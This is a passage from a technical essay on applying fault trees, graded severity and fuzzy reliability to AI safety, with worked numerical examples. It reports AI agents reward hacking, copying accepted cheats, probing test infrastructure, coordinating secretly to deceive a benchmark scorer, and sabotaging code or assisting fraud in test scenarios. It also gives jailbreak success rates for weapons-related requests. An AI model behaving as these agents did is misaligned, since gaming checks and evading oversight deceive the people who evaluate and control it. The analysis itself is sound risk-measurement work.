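Each additional percentage point of oddly phrased requests raises the probability of failure by 0.0009, nearly as much as the original estimate of 0.001. An attacker who always uses odd phrasing succeeds with probability 0.0903, or about once in 11 attempts. Over ten independent attempts, the attacker would succeed at least once with probability 0.61.

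Traffic records offer little protection against this. A context may be rare only because few people have discovered it, and its share of traffic could jump after someone posts the trick online. The analyst should therefore report the probability of failure in the worst known context for attackers, and the average probability for everyone else.

Results from public attack competitions suggest that success depends heavily on who chooses the requests. In one set of results from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security startup Gray Swan, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. The attacks succeeded 2.8% of the time, but only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever had a success. If every message had the same 2.8% chance, anyone who sent 100 would have had a 94% chance of at least one success. Many of those who never succeeded may have given up early,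 but some attackers had probably found better methods.

### Context as a variable in the tree

The repair is to calculate the tree separately within each context and average only at the end:

P(top event) = sum over all contexts c of P(c) × P(top event in context c)

In a decision diagram, the context becomes the first node, with one branch per context and different component probabilities below each branch. With universal generating functions, the analyst calculates one polynomial per context and then averages the coefficients. Both methods use the same structure function for every context.

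This requires a list of contexts, the frequency of each, and tests in each. Two three-state components in two contexts need nine numbers: four state probabilities per context and one frequency. Describing every pair of states directly takes only eight, but ten such components in two contexts need 41 numbers instead of 59,048. Even with two components, the analyst can reuse the state probabilities when the context frequencies change, which a single table of joint probabilities doesn't allow.

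Rare contexts need more than their share of the tests. A random sample of 1,000 harmful requests would include about 50 oddly phrased ones, enough to estimate the model's failure rate of 0.21 on them only to within about 11 percentage points. If half the sample were oddly phrased, the margin would shrink to less than 4 points. The analyst then weights the results by how often each kind of phrasing occurs in real use.

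The contexts also have to be narrow enough that failures within each are roughly independent. "Fog" may cover both thin mist and fog so thick that the detector picks up nothing, and treating failures as independent across that mixture would repeat the original error. The analyst can check by comparing how often components fail together in a context with how often they would if their failures were independent. Splitting contexts further leaves fewer tests for each, so it makes sense to stop when the two rates agree.

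Someone must also decide whether a target applies to the average or to every context. Pai defines safety objectives as limits on the average probability per flight. A detector could meet the target on average by keeping the share of images it misses in fog just under 0.18, but it would still overlook about one sign in 500 there, ten times the target. Passengers travelling in fog might reasonably object to that.

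Another option is to exclude the bad context. Pai wants the surrounding system to ensure that a learned component receives only inputs from the domain its developers defined. A fog sensor could switch off the alert and tell the pilots, so that they know about a failure they would otherwise miss. This is harder for a chatbot, because reliably recognising every disguised harmful request is most of what a good filter has to do.

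### Evidence from AI agents

Recent tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, show how much failure rates depend on the setting. Many of them measure reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. In November 2026, Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reported 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work:

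| Setting | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Empty record, first round | 33% |
| After seeing a cheat that was accepted | 94% |
| After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected | 34% |
| In a network, with a cheating neighbour | 44% |
| In a network, without one | 2% |

The effect persisted after the setting changed. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. An agent's context therefore includes what it has seen before as well as its current task.

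These agents differ from the detector in fog because one agent's failure creates the context for the next. If the first agent cheats with probability 0.33, and the second cheats with probability 0.94 after seeing that cheat accepted, both cheat with probability 0.33 × 0.94 = 0.31. Treating the agents as independent, each with a 0.33 chance of cheating, would give 0.11. A fixed list of contexts with fixed frequencies can't represent this dependence, so the tree must include the second agent's failure probability given the first agent's failure.

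Instructions also affect the chance of failure, and stricter ones sometimes raise it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. The cheating rate was 33.0% with the ordinary instructions and 8.5% with the strictest ones, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. But four of the models cheated more under stricter instructions. An analyst who applied the average improvement to one of those four would lower its estimated failure rate when the estimate should rise.

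The subject of a request also changes the rate, and by different amounts for different models. Gray Swan measures how often attacks seeking help with chemical or biological weapons succeed on the first attempt:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 2.1 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 1.1 |

An analyst could not assume that the subject affects one model's results the way it affects another's. Models' rankings can also change with the type of failure. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest cheating rates in the tracker, but that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection. In this attack, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

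The tracker's headline figure for cheating is an average over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, which could mean that it cheated in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others. In the second case, a company whose work resembles that one scenario would face a cheating rate 25 times the published one.

Faisal reports that Gray Swan also publishes the data by environment, which is the form a fault tree needs. These figures are less precise because Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario only five times. Five runs without a cheat are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a cheating rate as high as 45%. Even the average over all scenarios is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

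### Contexts nobody listed

Faisal also describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity benchmark. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. A fault tree with failure rates measured on isolated agents would have left out this contact between agents, which Vaid's results suggest can make cheating much more common.

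Pai attributes a model's failures on abnormal inputs to an inadequate description of its domain, and wants developers to include such inputs in both the description and the frequencies. This is useful because it stops anyone from dismissing a strange input as outside the analysis. But developers can't assign a frequency to an input nobody has imagined, and Pai's example assumes that the scene contains no other object that looks like a No Entry sign.

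Researchers can extend the list of contexts by deliberately building unusual situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that sabotaged code or assisted fraud in such scenarios. A case like this is a good reason to add a context to the tree, but its frequency in real use has to be estimated from other data.

Addressing the known cases may also shift failures to other cases. In Kouremetis's study, stricter instructions shifted the remaining cheating from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test's infrastructure. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable cheats in coding tasks and varies how much the instructions reveal about them, so researchers can check whether a warning also prevents cheats that it doesn't mention.

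An analyst can at least add an "other" branch to the tree for requests that fit no listed context. If 1% of requests fall in this branch and the model and filter always fail on them, the probability that both fail rises from 0.0048 to 0.99 × 0.0048 + 0.01, or about 0.015. About two thirds of that comes from the untested branch. Assuming certain failure may be far too pessimistic, but the 1% is also a guess, and it could be far too low if attackers find such a context first.

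## Graded harm and partial help to attackers as top events

Once each level of a graded top event has its own probability, the analyst can set a separate limit for each level. Aviation regulators have long set limits for failures this way.

### Severity classes in aviation

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), in which the US Federal Aviation Administration advises makers of airliners, has five classes of failure:

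| Class | Typical effect on passengers | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | inconvenience | no limit |
| Minor | discomfort | about 10⁻³ |
| Major | distress, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ |

The manufacturer lists what could go wrong with the aircraft, classifies each failure by its effects, and shows that it is rare enough. A fault tree is one way to show this. The limits are not exact, so a calculated probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ can still pass as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹. The FAA generally considers a calculation alone insufficient for a catastrophic failure. It also requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, with narrow exceptions. If a fully harmful answer counted as a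 catastrophe, an AI model without a filter would break that rule no matter how rarely it gave such an answer.

The limits apply separately to each item on the list. An aircraft with 100 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at the limit, would have a catastrophe about once in ten million flight hours instead of once in a billion. For a single graded top event that covers the whole system, the analyst needs exceedance probabilities, which are the chances of harm at a given level or worse.

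The strict and lenient trees in the running example already give a probability of 0.02 for an answer that is at least partly harmful and 0.001 for one that is fully harmful. If the company sets limits of 0.03 and 0.0005, the system meets the limit for partial harm but has twice the allowed probability of full harm.

The limit needs the words "or worse" because a company could otherwise improve its result by making some partly harmful answers fully harmful, which would remove them from the count. An exceedance probability includes every outcome at or above a given level of harm, so it never falls when an outcome gets worse.

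### The legal threshold in California

*California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature's law on the most advanced AI models, defines catastrophic risk with only one level. The definition covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon.

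Used as a top event, this definition puts an incident that seriously injures 51 people in the same category as one that kills a million. An incident with exactly 50 victims falls outside the definition, and so do twenty separate incidents with 40 victims each, unless they cause enough property damage. The definition also doesn't include a probability, so people can disagree about how likely a harm has to be for its risk to count as "material".

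Small changes in wording also change which incidents count. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply with this law, gives a figure of more than 50 fatalities and leaves out serious injuries. An incident with 51 serious injuries and no deaths would exceed California's threshold but not OpenAI's, although OpenAI presents its figure as one example of severe harm and not as the whole definition.

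### Weights for partial and full harm

A company needs more than exceedance probabilities to decide whether to work on the many mild cases or the few severe ones. It also needs a severity weight for each level, a number that expresses how bad a case at that level is compared with cases at other levels.

Out of 10,000 harmful requests in the running example, about 10 lead to fully harmful answers and 190 to partly harmful ones. If a fully harmful answer has a weight of 100 and a partly harmful one a weight of 5, the fully harmful answers contribute 10 × 100 = 1,000 points and the partly harmful ones 190 × 5 = 950. A different weight for partial harm can reverse the order:

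| Weight of a partly harmful answer | 190 partly harmful answers | 10 fully harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 950 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 1,140 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 3,800 | 1,000 |

The two contributions are equal at a weight of about 5.3. If the company can halve only one kind of answer, it should halve the fully harmful ones if the weight is 5 and the partly harmful ones if the weight is 6. More testing of the model can't settle which weight is right, because the weights are value judgements.

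Aviation's limits imply a similar judgement. Finding them all equally tolerable amounts to treating a catastrophic failure as 100 times as bad as a hazardous one and a million times as bad as a minor one. If the same factor of 100 separated neighbouring levels of harm in answers, a partly harmful answer would have a weight of 1, and the ten fully harmful answers would dominate.

The weights also depend on which cases share a level. The 190 partly harmful answers consist of 120 from which the filter removed the worst part, 40 that passed it untouched, and 30 that were fully harmful until the filter removed the worst part. If their weights are 1, 5 and 20, the total is 120 + 200 + 600 = 920 points. This is close to the earlier 950, but nearly two thirds of it now comes from 30 answers. A company trying to reduce this total would start with what the filter leaves behind in fully harmful answers.

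A weighted total can also hide a change that people care about. The 1,950 points in the original example could instead come from 390 partly harmful answers and no fully harmful ones. Some people would much prefer that outcome, so it makes sense to keep the limits on exceedance probabilities alongside the total.

### Uplift as a change in probability

When a harmful request comes from someone planning an attack, the weights can have a firmer basis. What matters then is how much the answer improves the attacker's chance of success. This increase is called uplift:

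uplift = P(success with the AI system's help) − P(success without it)

Suppose an attacker succeeds 1% of the time without help, 1.2% of the time with a partly harmful answer and 3% of the time with a fully harmful one. These numbers are invented. Multiplying each uplift by the probability of that kind of answer gives the added probability of a successful attack per request:

| Answer | Probability | Uplift | Added probability of success |
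|---|---|---|---|
| Partly harmful | 0.019 | 0.002 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Fully harmful | 0.001 | 0.02 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

Each partly harmful answer adds a tenth as much as a fully harmful one, but there are 19 times as many, so partly harmful answers account for about two thirds of the total of 5.8 × 10⁻⁵.

A yes-or-no top event would have given a wrong figure whichever threshold the analyst chose. If only fully harmful answers count, the result is 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, which leaves out most of the problem. If every harmful answer counts and is assigned the full uplift of 0.02, the result is 0.02 × 0.02 = 4 × 10⁻⁴, about seven times too high.

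The calculation assumes that each attacker makes one request. An attacker who combines several partial answers into a complete one could gain much more than 0.2 percentage points.

Uplift also doesn't account for how many people attempt an attack. If 10,000 attackers make one request each, about 100 would succeed without any help, and the AI system's answers add 0.58 successes. If 100 more people attempt an attack because such a system exists, they add about one success, which is more than the answers add.

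Studies often report uplift as a ratio instead of a difference. Increases from 1% to 3% and from 20% to 60% are both threefold, but the second produces twenty times as many additional successes. To use a ratio in the tree, the analyst has to know the baseline and calculate the difference as baseline × (ratio − 1).

### A trial in a real laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026). Nobody knew how much this ability would help beginners with hands-on work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial in summer 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

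The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Random assignment gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. They worked without guidance for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus. The people judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was a yes-or-no measure of whether a person completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI help did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with AI help cutting the success rate to a quarter or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

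The results for partial progress were somewhat different. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed the step. Using a statistical model of how far people got, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI help had a positive effect, depending on the task. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

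The results for the 21 steps are weaker evidence than they seem. Anyone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so one group's early lead reappears in the later steps. The step-by-step analysis was also exploratory, and the researchers did it after fixing their main outcome. The results give good reason to expect some benefit from AI help, but a new trial would have to confirm it.

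Even so, the trial supports measuring ordered states. When almost nobody finishes, a yes-or-no outcome discards most of the information that 153 people produced in eight weeks. But a participant who gets halfway has not done half the harm. In a fault tree, progress matters only to the extent that it raises the probability of finishing, and too few participants finished to measure that increase well.

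### Where the participants got stuck

Ordered states help to predict what a better model would change, provided that someone has measured the states properly. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the AI group's laboratory notebooks for one of the tasks. The original coding credited 56 participants with choosing the right materials. But many of them had requested wrong materials along with the right ones and then used the wrong ones. By the stricter count, the group thinned out like this:

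| Stage | People | Share of those at the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Started in the AI group | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right materials | 33 | 55% |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 | 88% |
| Completed the task | 12 | 41% |

Multiplying the four percentages gives 12/77, or 16%. This is the AND rule for dependent events.

Suppose a newer model gives everyone who requests materials the right advice about materials and method. Under the original coding, only four people had gone wrong, so successes would rise from 12 to about 60 × 12/56 = 13. Under the stricter coding, they would rise to about 60 × 12/29 = 25. The second estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly in 2025 may also have been better with their hands. The final count of 12 is the same under both codings, so it can't be used to tell whether the potential gain is small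 or large.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in the 2025 trial. The trial is therefore a poor guide to the uplift that current models provide.

Even the 2025 models helped a great deal on tasks without manual work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners difficult computer-based biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The groups were small, with 10 participants for written questions and 47 for programming tasks.

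Putting this factor of four directly into an attack chain would be a mistake, because a fourfold improvement at one stage makes overall success four times as likely only if the additional people who pass that stage do as well as the others at later stages. People who needed AI help to plan an experiment may be worse than average at carrying it out.

### When graded scores turn into a yes or no

Some studies collect graded results and then reduce them to a verdict. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one such study, led by researchers at Amazon. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) In it, 527 people without specialist training wrote attack plans for invented scenarios, using either an AI model or ordinary internet search. Nobody carried out any plan. Experts who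 did not know which plans involved the model scored them for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success.

The study counted uplift as "material" only if the model raised the average on at least one measure by at least 10% of the scale and the increase was statistically significant. The model also had to help both people who started from nothing and people who were improving an existing plan. The results met these criteria for one of the four types of weapon, and Amazon added safeguards and tested the model again before wider release.

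Nobody can reinterpret such a rule after seeing the results, but an average can hide the cases that matter most. On the study's 11-point scales, 10% of the range is one point. A model that raised every plan by one point would meet the cut-off, while a model that raised one plan in ten by nine points would raise the average by only 0.9 and miss it. The second model could be much more dangerous if only very good plans have a chance of working. An exceedance probability, such as the share of plans that score at least 8, would show the difference.

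### Help compared with what?

Uplift also depends on what an attacker could use instead. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which the AI developer Reflection compared its model Beam with Kimi K3, which was already available. Participants with Beam scored lower on a plan, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reflection used the result as one input to its release decision.

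Comparing a new model with existing models is narrower than comparing it with internet search, because it measures only what the new model adds to the AI help already available. Suppose an existing model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 2.9%, and a new model raises it to 3%. The new model's uplift is 2 percentage points over no AI help but only 0.1 points over the existing model. A developer interested in the effect of one release would use the smaller figure. But if every developer did so, each release could add a tenth of a point without crossing a threshold, while the attacker's chance of success kept rising.

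OpenAI avoids that drift in its governance framework by comparing help for beginners with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares its models with a situation without generative AI.

### Capability levels at AI companies

AI companies have published levels of their own, which are meant to trigger safeguards. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared those for cyberattacks in July 2026:

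| Company and version | Levels for cyberattacks | What defines a level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High and Critical | what the model can do |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | one | additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | none | |

Anthropic previously listed cyberattacks as a possible danger without setting a threshold. It later dropped the category but continued to test for them. To reach OpenAI's High level, a model must be able to remove existing bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. To reach Critical, it must be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model can reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's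 threshold, because OpenAI's level concerns ability and Google DeepMind's concerns harm.

Levels of ability describe the state of one component, the model, rather than the top event. Harm also depends on the safeguards around the model and on who has access to it. A very capable model behind good safeguards can lead to less harm than a weaker one that anyone can download and modify. Google DeepMind's definition comes closer to a graded top event because it refers to expected harm, but it has only one level.

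The levels may not form a single ranking either. OpenAI's governance framework puts a model in tier 2 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks if it helps beginners create known threats, and in tier 3 if it helps experts develop a dangerous new one. A model that talks to experts in their own terms might help them without being able to help beginners. This is plausible because beginners in the laboratory trial often couldn't get accurate advice from models that did very well on expert questions. The two abilities may therefore need a partial order, like the pipeline's safe and dangerous failures.

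### Misuse models with a continuous scale

Anterola and colleagues go further than comparing definitions and try to express cyber thresholds in money. They build on a six-step method that Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI published in 2025. For each type of attack, the expected harm per year is:

expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

The harm due to AI is the formula's result with AI minus its result without AI, added up over all types of attack. Because the formula includes the number of attempts, it accounts for the additional attackers whom uplift leaves out. The result is also multiplied by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers, lower if access is restricted, and possibly higher if anyone can download the model.

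The probability of success comes from a small fault tree whose top event is the attacker's success. An attacker has to pass every phase, so the phases feed an AND gate whose inputs are conditional probabilities, as in the laboratory example. There can be several ways in, such as a deceptive email or a software flaw, and these feed an OR gate.

The model's weak point is its input values. It puts the total harm from cybercrime without AI at $500 billion per year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 1% increase would therefore add between $1 billion and $10 billion per year. Anterola and colleagues describe their values for success probabilities, numbers of attacks and release conditions as illustrative assumptions. They conclude that the evidence is too weak to support any number for biological attacks.

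The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to calculate the probability of errors by pilots and mechanics, who are trying to do their jobs well. This is a reason for caution about misuse models, which need probabilities for the actions of people who are actively looking for any method that works.

The step from uplift to harm is also uncertain. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected that if a future version of the laboratory trial found fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. This would make sense if, for example, a quarter of the present risk came from people whose chances of causing an outbreak would grow fivefold, since 0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2.

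Expected harm is graded in that it counts every dollar of damage, but it doesn't distinguish mild events from severe ones. One attack that causes $2 billion in damage adds as much to the total as 2,000 attacks that cause $1 million each, yet only the single large attack could meet California's definition. A misuse model would be more useful to a regulator if it also gave the expected number of attacks per year that cause at least $1 million, $100 million and $1 billion in damage.

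### The case for sharp thresholds

A graded result is not enough to decide whether to release a model, which is a yes-or-no choice. Unless a company decides in advance which result would stop a release, it can always describe the latest result as only slightly worse than the last one.

When a model's results cross a threshold, the developer takes on specific obligations. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked that possibility, along with a security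 incident, to stronger monitoring and security. The new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold and required stronger safeguards. A gradual rise in a risk score might not have led to such burdensome steps so quickly.

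A threshold still needs a rule for uncertain evidence, and companies have chosen opposite ones. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. In the Amazon study, uplift counted only if it was statistically significant. In the laboratory trial, the interval for the success ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the threshold were a doubling of the success rate, a company using the first rule would treat it as crossed, while a company using the second would not. A small or badly designed trial therefore makes a company more careful under the first rule and less careful under the second.

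Developers can also change the thresholds. Constantin reports that OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after Astra came close to the Critical level. There may be good reasons for this, but a developer that revises its thresholds while a model is approaching them loses some of the benefit of having set them in advance.

A graded top event can still support a sharp rule for action. The company in the running example could commit to withdrawing the model if the probability of a fully harmful answer rises above 0.002, or if the probability of a partly harmful answer or worse rises above 0.03. Both limits are as definite as California's, and the second would also require the company to act on a surge in partial help that left the number of fully harmful answers unchanged.

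## Failure states with no sharp boundary

A limit on harmful answers works only if people agree which answers are harmful. If a user asks how to get into a neighbour's house, a refusal is harmless and complete instructions for picking the lock are harmful. An answer that explains in general terms how locks work and adds that cheap ones are easy to pick is somewhat harmful. Two people who have read all of it can still disagree about whether the model failed.

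Lotfi Zadeh proposed fuzzy sets for classes of this kind. An object can belong to a fuzzy set with any membership grade from 0 to 1, whereas it is either in an ordinary set or not. In *Fuzzy Sets*, Zadeh (1965) uses the example of numbers "much greater than 1" and suggests grades of 0.01 for 5, 0.2 for 10 and 0.95 for 100. He calls such a description precise but subjective. An analyst could similarly define a fuzzy set of harmful answers in which the refusal has grade 0, the general explanation 0.4 and the full instructions 1.

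### Vagueness and uncertainty

A grade of 0.4 is the degree to which the answer counts as harmful, not a 40% chance that it is harmful. The analyst knows exactly what the answer says and has nothing left to find out. Zadeh attributes the imprecision to the lack of sharp criteria for membership rather than to random variables.

A failure can also be uncertain without being vague. If the company defines a harmful answer as one that names a tool for opening the lock, the definition is sharp, but nobody knows whether the next answer will meet it. More testing reduces this uncertainty, but reducing vagueness requires deciding what "harmful" means.

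Phelps (1984), in *Fuzzy Sets, Probability & the Nature of Uncertainty*, distinguishes judgements of frequency from judgements of similarity, and concludes that probability is the natural tool for the first and that fuzzy sets fit the second better. Whether a psychiatrist's couch is more like a chair or a bed is a question of similarity, which counting couches won't answer. An AI model raises both problems, because its next answer is uncertain and may also be a borderline case.

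### The probability of a fuzzy event

Zadeh combined the two in 1968, in *Probability measures of fuzzy events*. A fuzzy event is one to which an outcome can belong to some grade, such as "the user receives a harmful answer". Its probability is:

P(fuzzy event) = sum over all outcomes x of P(x) × μ(x)

Here μ(x) is the membership grade of outcome x, so the result is the expected value of the grade. If every grade is 0 or 1, the formula gives the ordinary probability. According to *Fuzzy Set Theory* (Zimmermann, 2001), the definition was plausible but had no axiomatic justification until Smets supplied one in 1982.

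For the AI model and its filter, let the failure grades be 1 for state 0, 0.4 for state 1 and 0 for state 2. With the state probabilities from the maximum rule, the result is:

0.001 × 1 + 0.019 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.0086

An analyst could do the same arithmetic without fuzzy sets by giving the states severity weights of 1, 0.4 and 0 and calculating the average severity. Only the name of the result would differ. Cecile, McLeish and colleagues (2013), in *Induction and Uncertainty Management Techniques Applied to Veterinary Medical Diagnosis*, object to calling the result a probability because, in their view, Zadeh's formula yields "the expected truth value of a fuzzy event".

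The objection matters in practice. The figure of 86 per 10,000 harmful requests is a weighted total of 10 fully harmful answers and 190 partly harmful ones, so it is not the frequency of any event.

The number also gives misleading results in formulas meant for probabilities. Over 100 independent requests, the usual calculation gives a 1 − 0.9914¹⁰⁰ = 58% chance of at least one failure. This matches neither the 10% chance of at least one fully harmful answer nor the 87% chance of at least one answer that is partly harmful or worse.

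Yager proposed an alternative that Zimmermann also describes. For each grade from 0 to 1, it gives the probability that the outcome reaches at least that grade. In the running example, this is 0.02 for every grade above 0 and up to 0.4, and 0.001 for every higher one. The strict and lenient binary trees give the same two probabilities. Yager's version keeps them separate, while Zadeh's combines them into a weighted average, 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0086. Cecile and colleagues, who wanted to predict which horses with colic needed surgery, preferred Yager's version.

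So far, the failure has been fuzzy and the probabilities of the outcomes have been ordinary numbers. The fuzzy fault trees of Dang and colleagues instead treat failure as yes-or-no and make its probability fuzzy.

### Cai's fuzzy-state reliability

Kai-Yuan Cai and his colleagues at Beihang University in Beijing built theories that drop either the yes-or-no assumption about failure or the use of probabilities. In *Fuzzy states as a basis for a theory of fuzzy reliability*, Cai, Wen and Zhang (1993) keep probabilities but make the states fuzzy. They call this "profust" reliability, from "probability" and "fuzzy-state". In *Fuzzy variables as a basis for a theory of fuzzy reliability*, they question the use of probabilities when samples are small and use possibility measures instead.

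Profust theory defines a system's reliability over a period as the probability that no transition from fuzzy success to fuzzy failure occurs. Under the grading method in *A Health Monitoring Method for Li-ion Batteries Based on Profust Reliability Theory* (Zhao, Quan and Cai, 2013), if each state's success grade is 1 minus its failure grade, a transition counts by the amount it raises the failure grade. With the grades above, a drop from state 2 to state 1 counts 0.4, a further drop to state 0 counts 0.6, and an improvement counts 0. If every request starts with the user unharmed (state 2), the reliability for one request is 1 − 0.0086 = 0.9914.

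When Zhao and colleagues applied the definition to a battery, they noticed that one that had already failed completely got a reliability of 1, because it couldn't make a transition to failure. They corrected this by multiplying by the probability that the battery was still in the fuzzy success state at the previous charge. Single requests to a chatbot don't need the correction because each one starts afresh, but a long conversation in which the user already has the harmful material would need it.

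### Minimum or product

An analyst who starts with grades for the components, rather than for the system's states, also needs a rule for combining them at an AND gate. For membership in both of two sets, Zadeh used the smaller of the two grades, and he defined their product as a separate operation. The two rules give the same result when every grade is 0 or 1, but the product is smaller when both grades are between 0 and 1.

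Suppose the model and the filter each have failure grades of 1, 0.4 and 0 in states 0, 1 and 2. Four pairs of states have a grade above zero:

| Model | Filter | Probability | Smaller grade | Product of grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.012 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.003 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| **Expected grade** | | | **0.0086** | **0.0057** |

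An analyst who uses the product can multiply the components' fuzzy failure probabilities directly. The model's is 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.052, the filter's is 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.11, and 0.052 × 0.11 = 0.0057. This looks like the ordinary AND formula, so an analyst could easily use it without noticing that it involves a choice about grades as well as the assumption that the components are independent. An analyst who uses the minimum has to take the smaller grade within each pair of states before averaging. Taking the smaller of 0.052 and 0.11 instead gives 0.052, which is six times too high.

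The minimum rule matches the multi-state structure. Under the maximum rule, the system is in the better of its two components' states, and a better state has a smaller failure grade. The minimum of the components' grades is therefore the grade of the system's state, whatever grade between 0 and 1 the analyst gives to state 1. The product assigns a pair of degraded components a grade of 0.16, which none of the three system states has.

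Another way to see the difference is to pick a cut-off at random between 0 and 1 and count a state as a failure if its grade is at least that high. State 1 then counts as a failure 40% of the time. Using one cut-off for both components gives the strict tree 40% of the time and the lenient tree otherwise, which averages to 0.0086. Picking a separate cut-off for each component brings in the two inconsistent trees from the first section, which are strict about one component and lenient about the other:

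0.16 × 0.02 + 0.24 × 0.005 + 0.24 × 0.004 + 0.36 × 0.001 = 0.0057

So the minimum holds both components to the same standard, and the product doesn't.

The product is right when the model's grade is the share of its answer that is harmful and the filter's grade is the share of harmful material it lets through. If both grades were 40% for a degraded model and a degraded filter, 16% of the answer would reach the user as harmful text. The filter in the example removes the worst part instead, so its grade isn't the share it lets through.

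Neither rule fits the capped sum, in which two partial protections make a full one. In that structure, a pair of degraded components must have grade 0. Adding the two grades, subtracting 1 and replacing any negative result with 0 gives that grade, and the expected grade falls to 0.0038. The same components behind the same AND gate can have an expected grade of 0.0086, 0.0057 or 0.0038, depending on the rule. An analyst should therefore fill in the table of system states first and then look for a rule that reproduces it.

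Phelps complains that modellers do the reverse, starting with the minimum and maximum by default and swapping in ad hoc rules when the results look wrong. He also cites a counterexample from Osherson and Smith. A goldfish is a more typical pet fish than it is a typical pet or a typical fish, so its grade for the combination should be higher than either separate grade. Neither the minimum nor the product can produce a higher grade.

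An OR gate usually takes the maximum of its inputs' grades. This rule also can't represent three partly harmful answers that together give complete instructions, but adding their grades and capping the total at 1 can.

### Grades or stated weights

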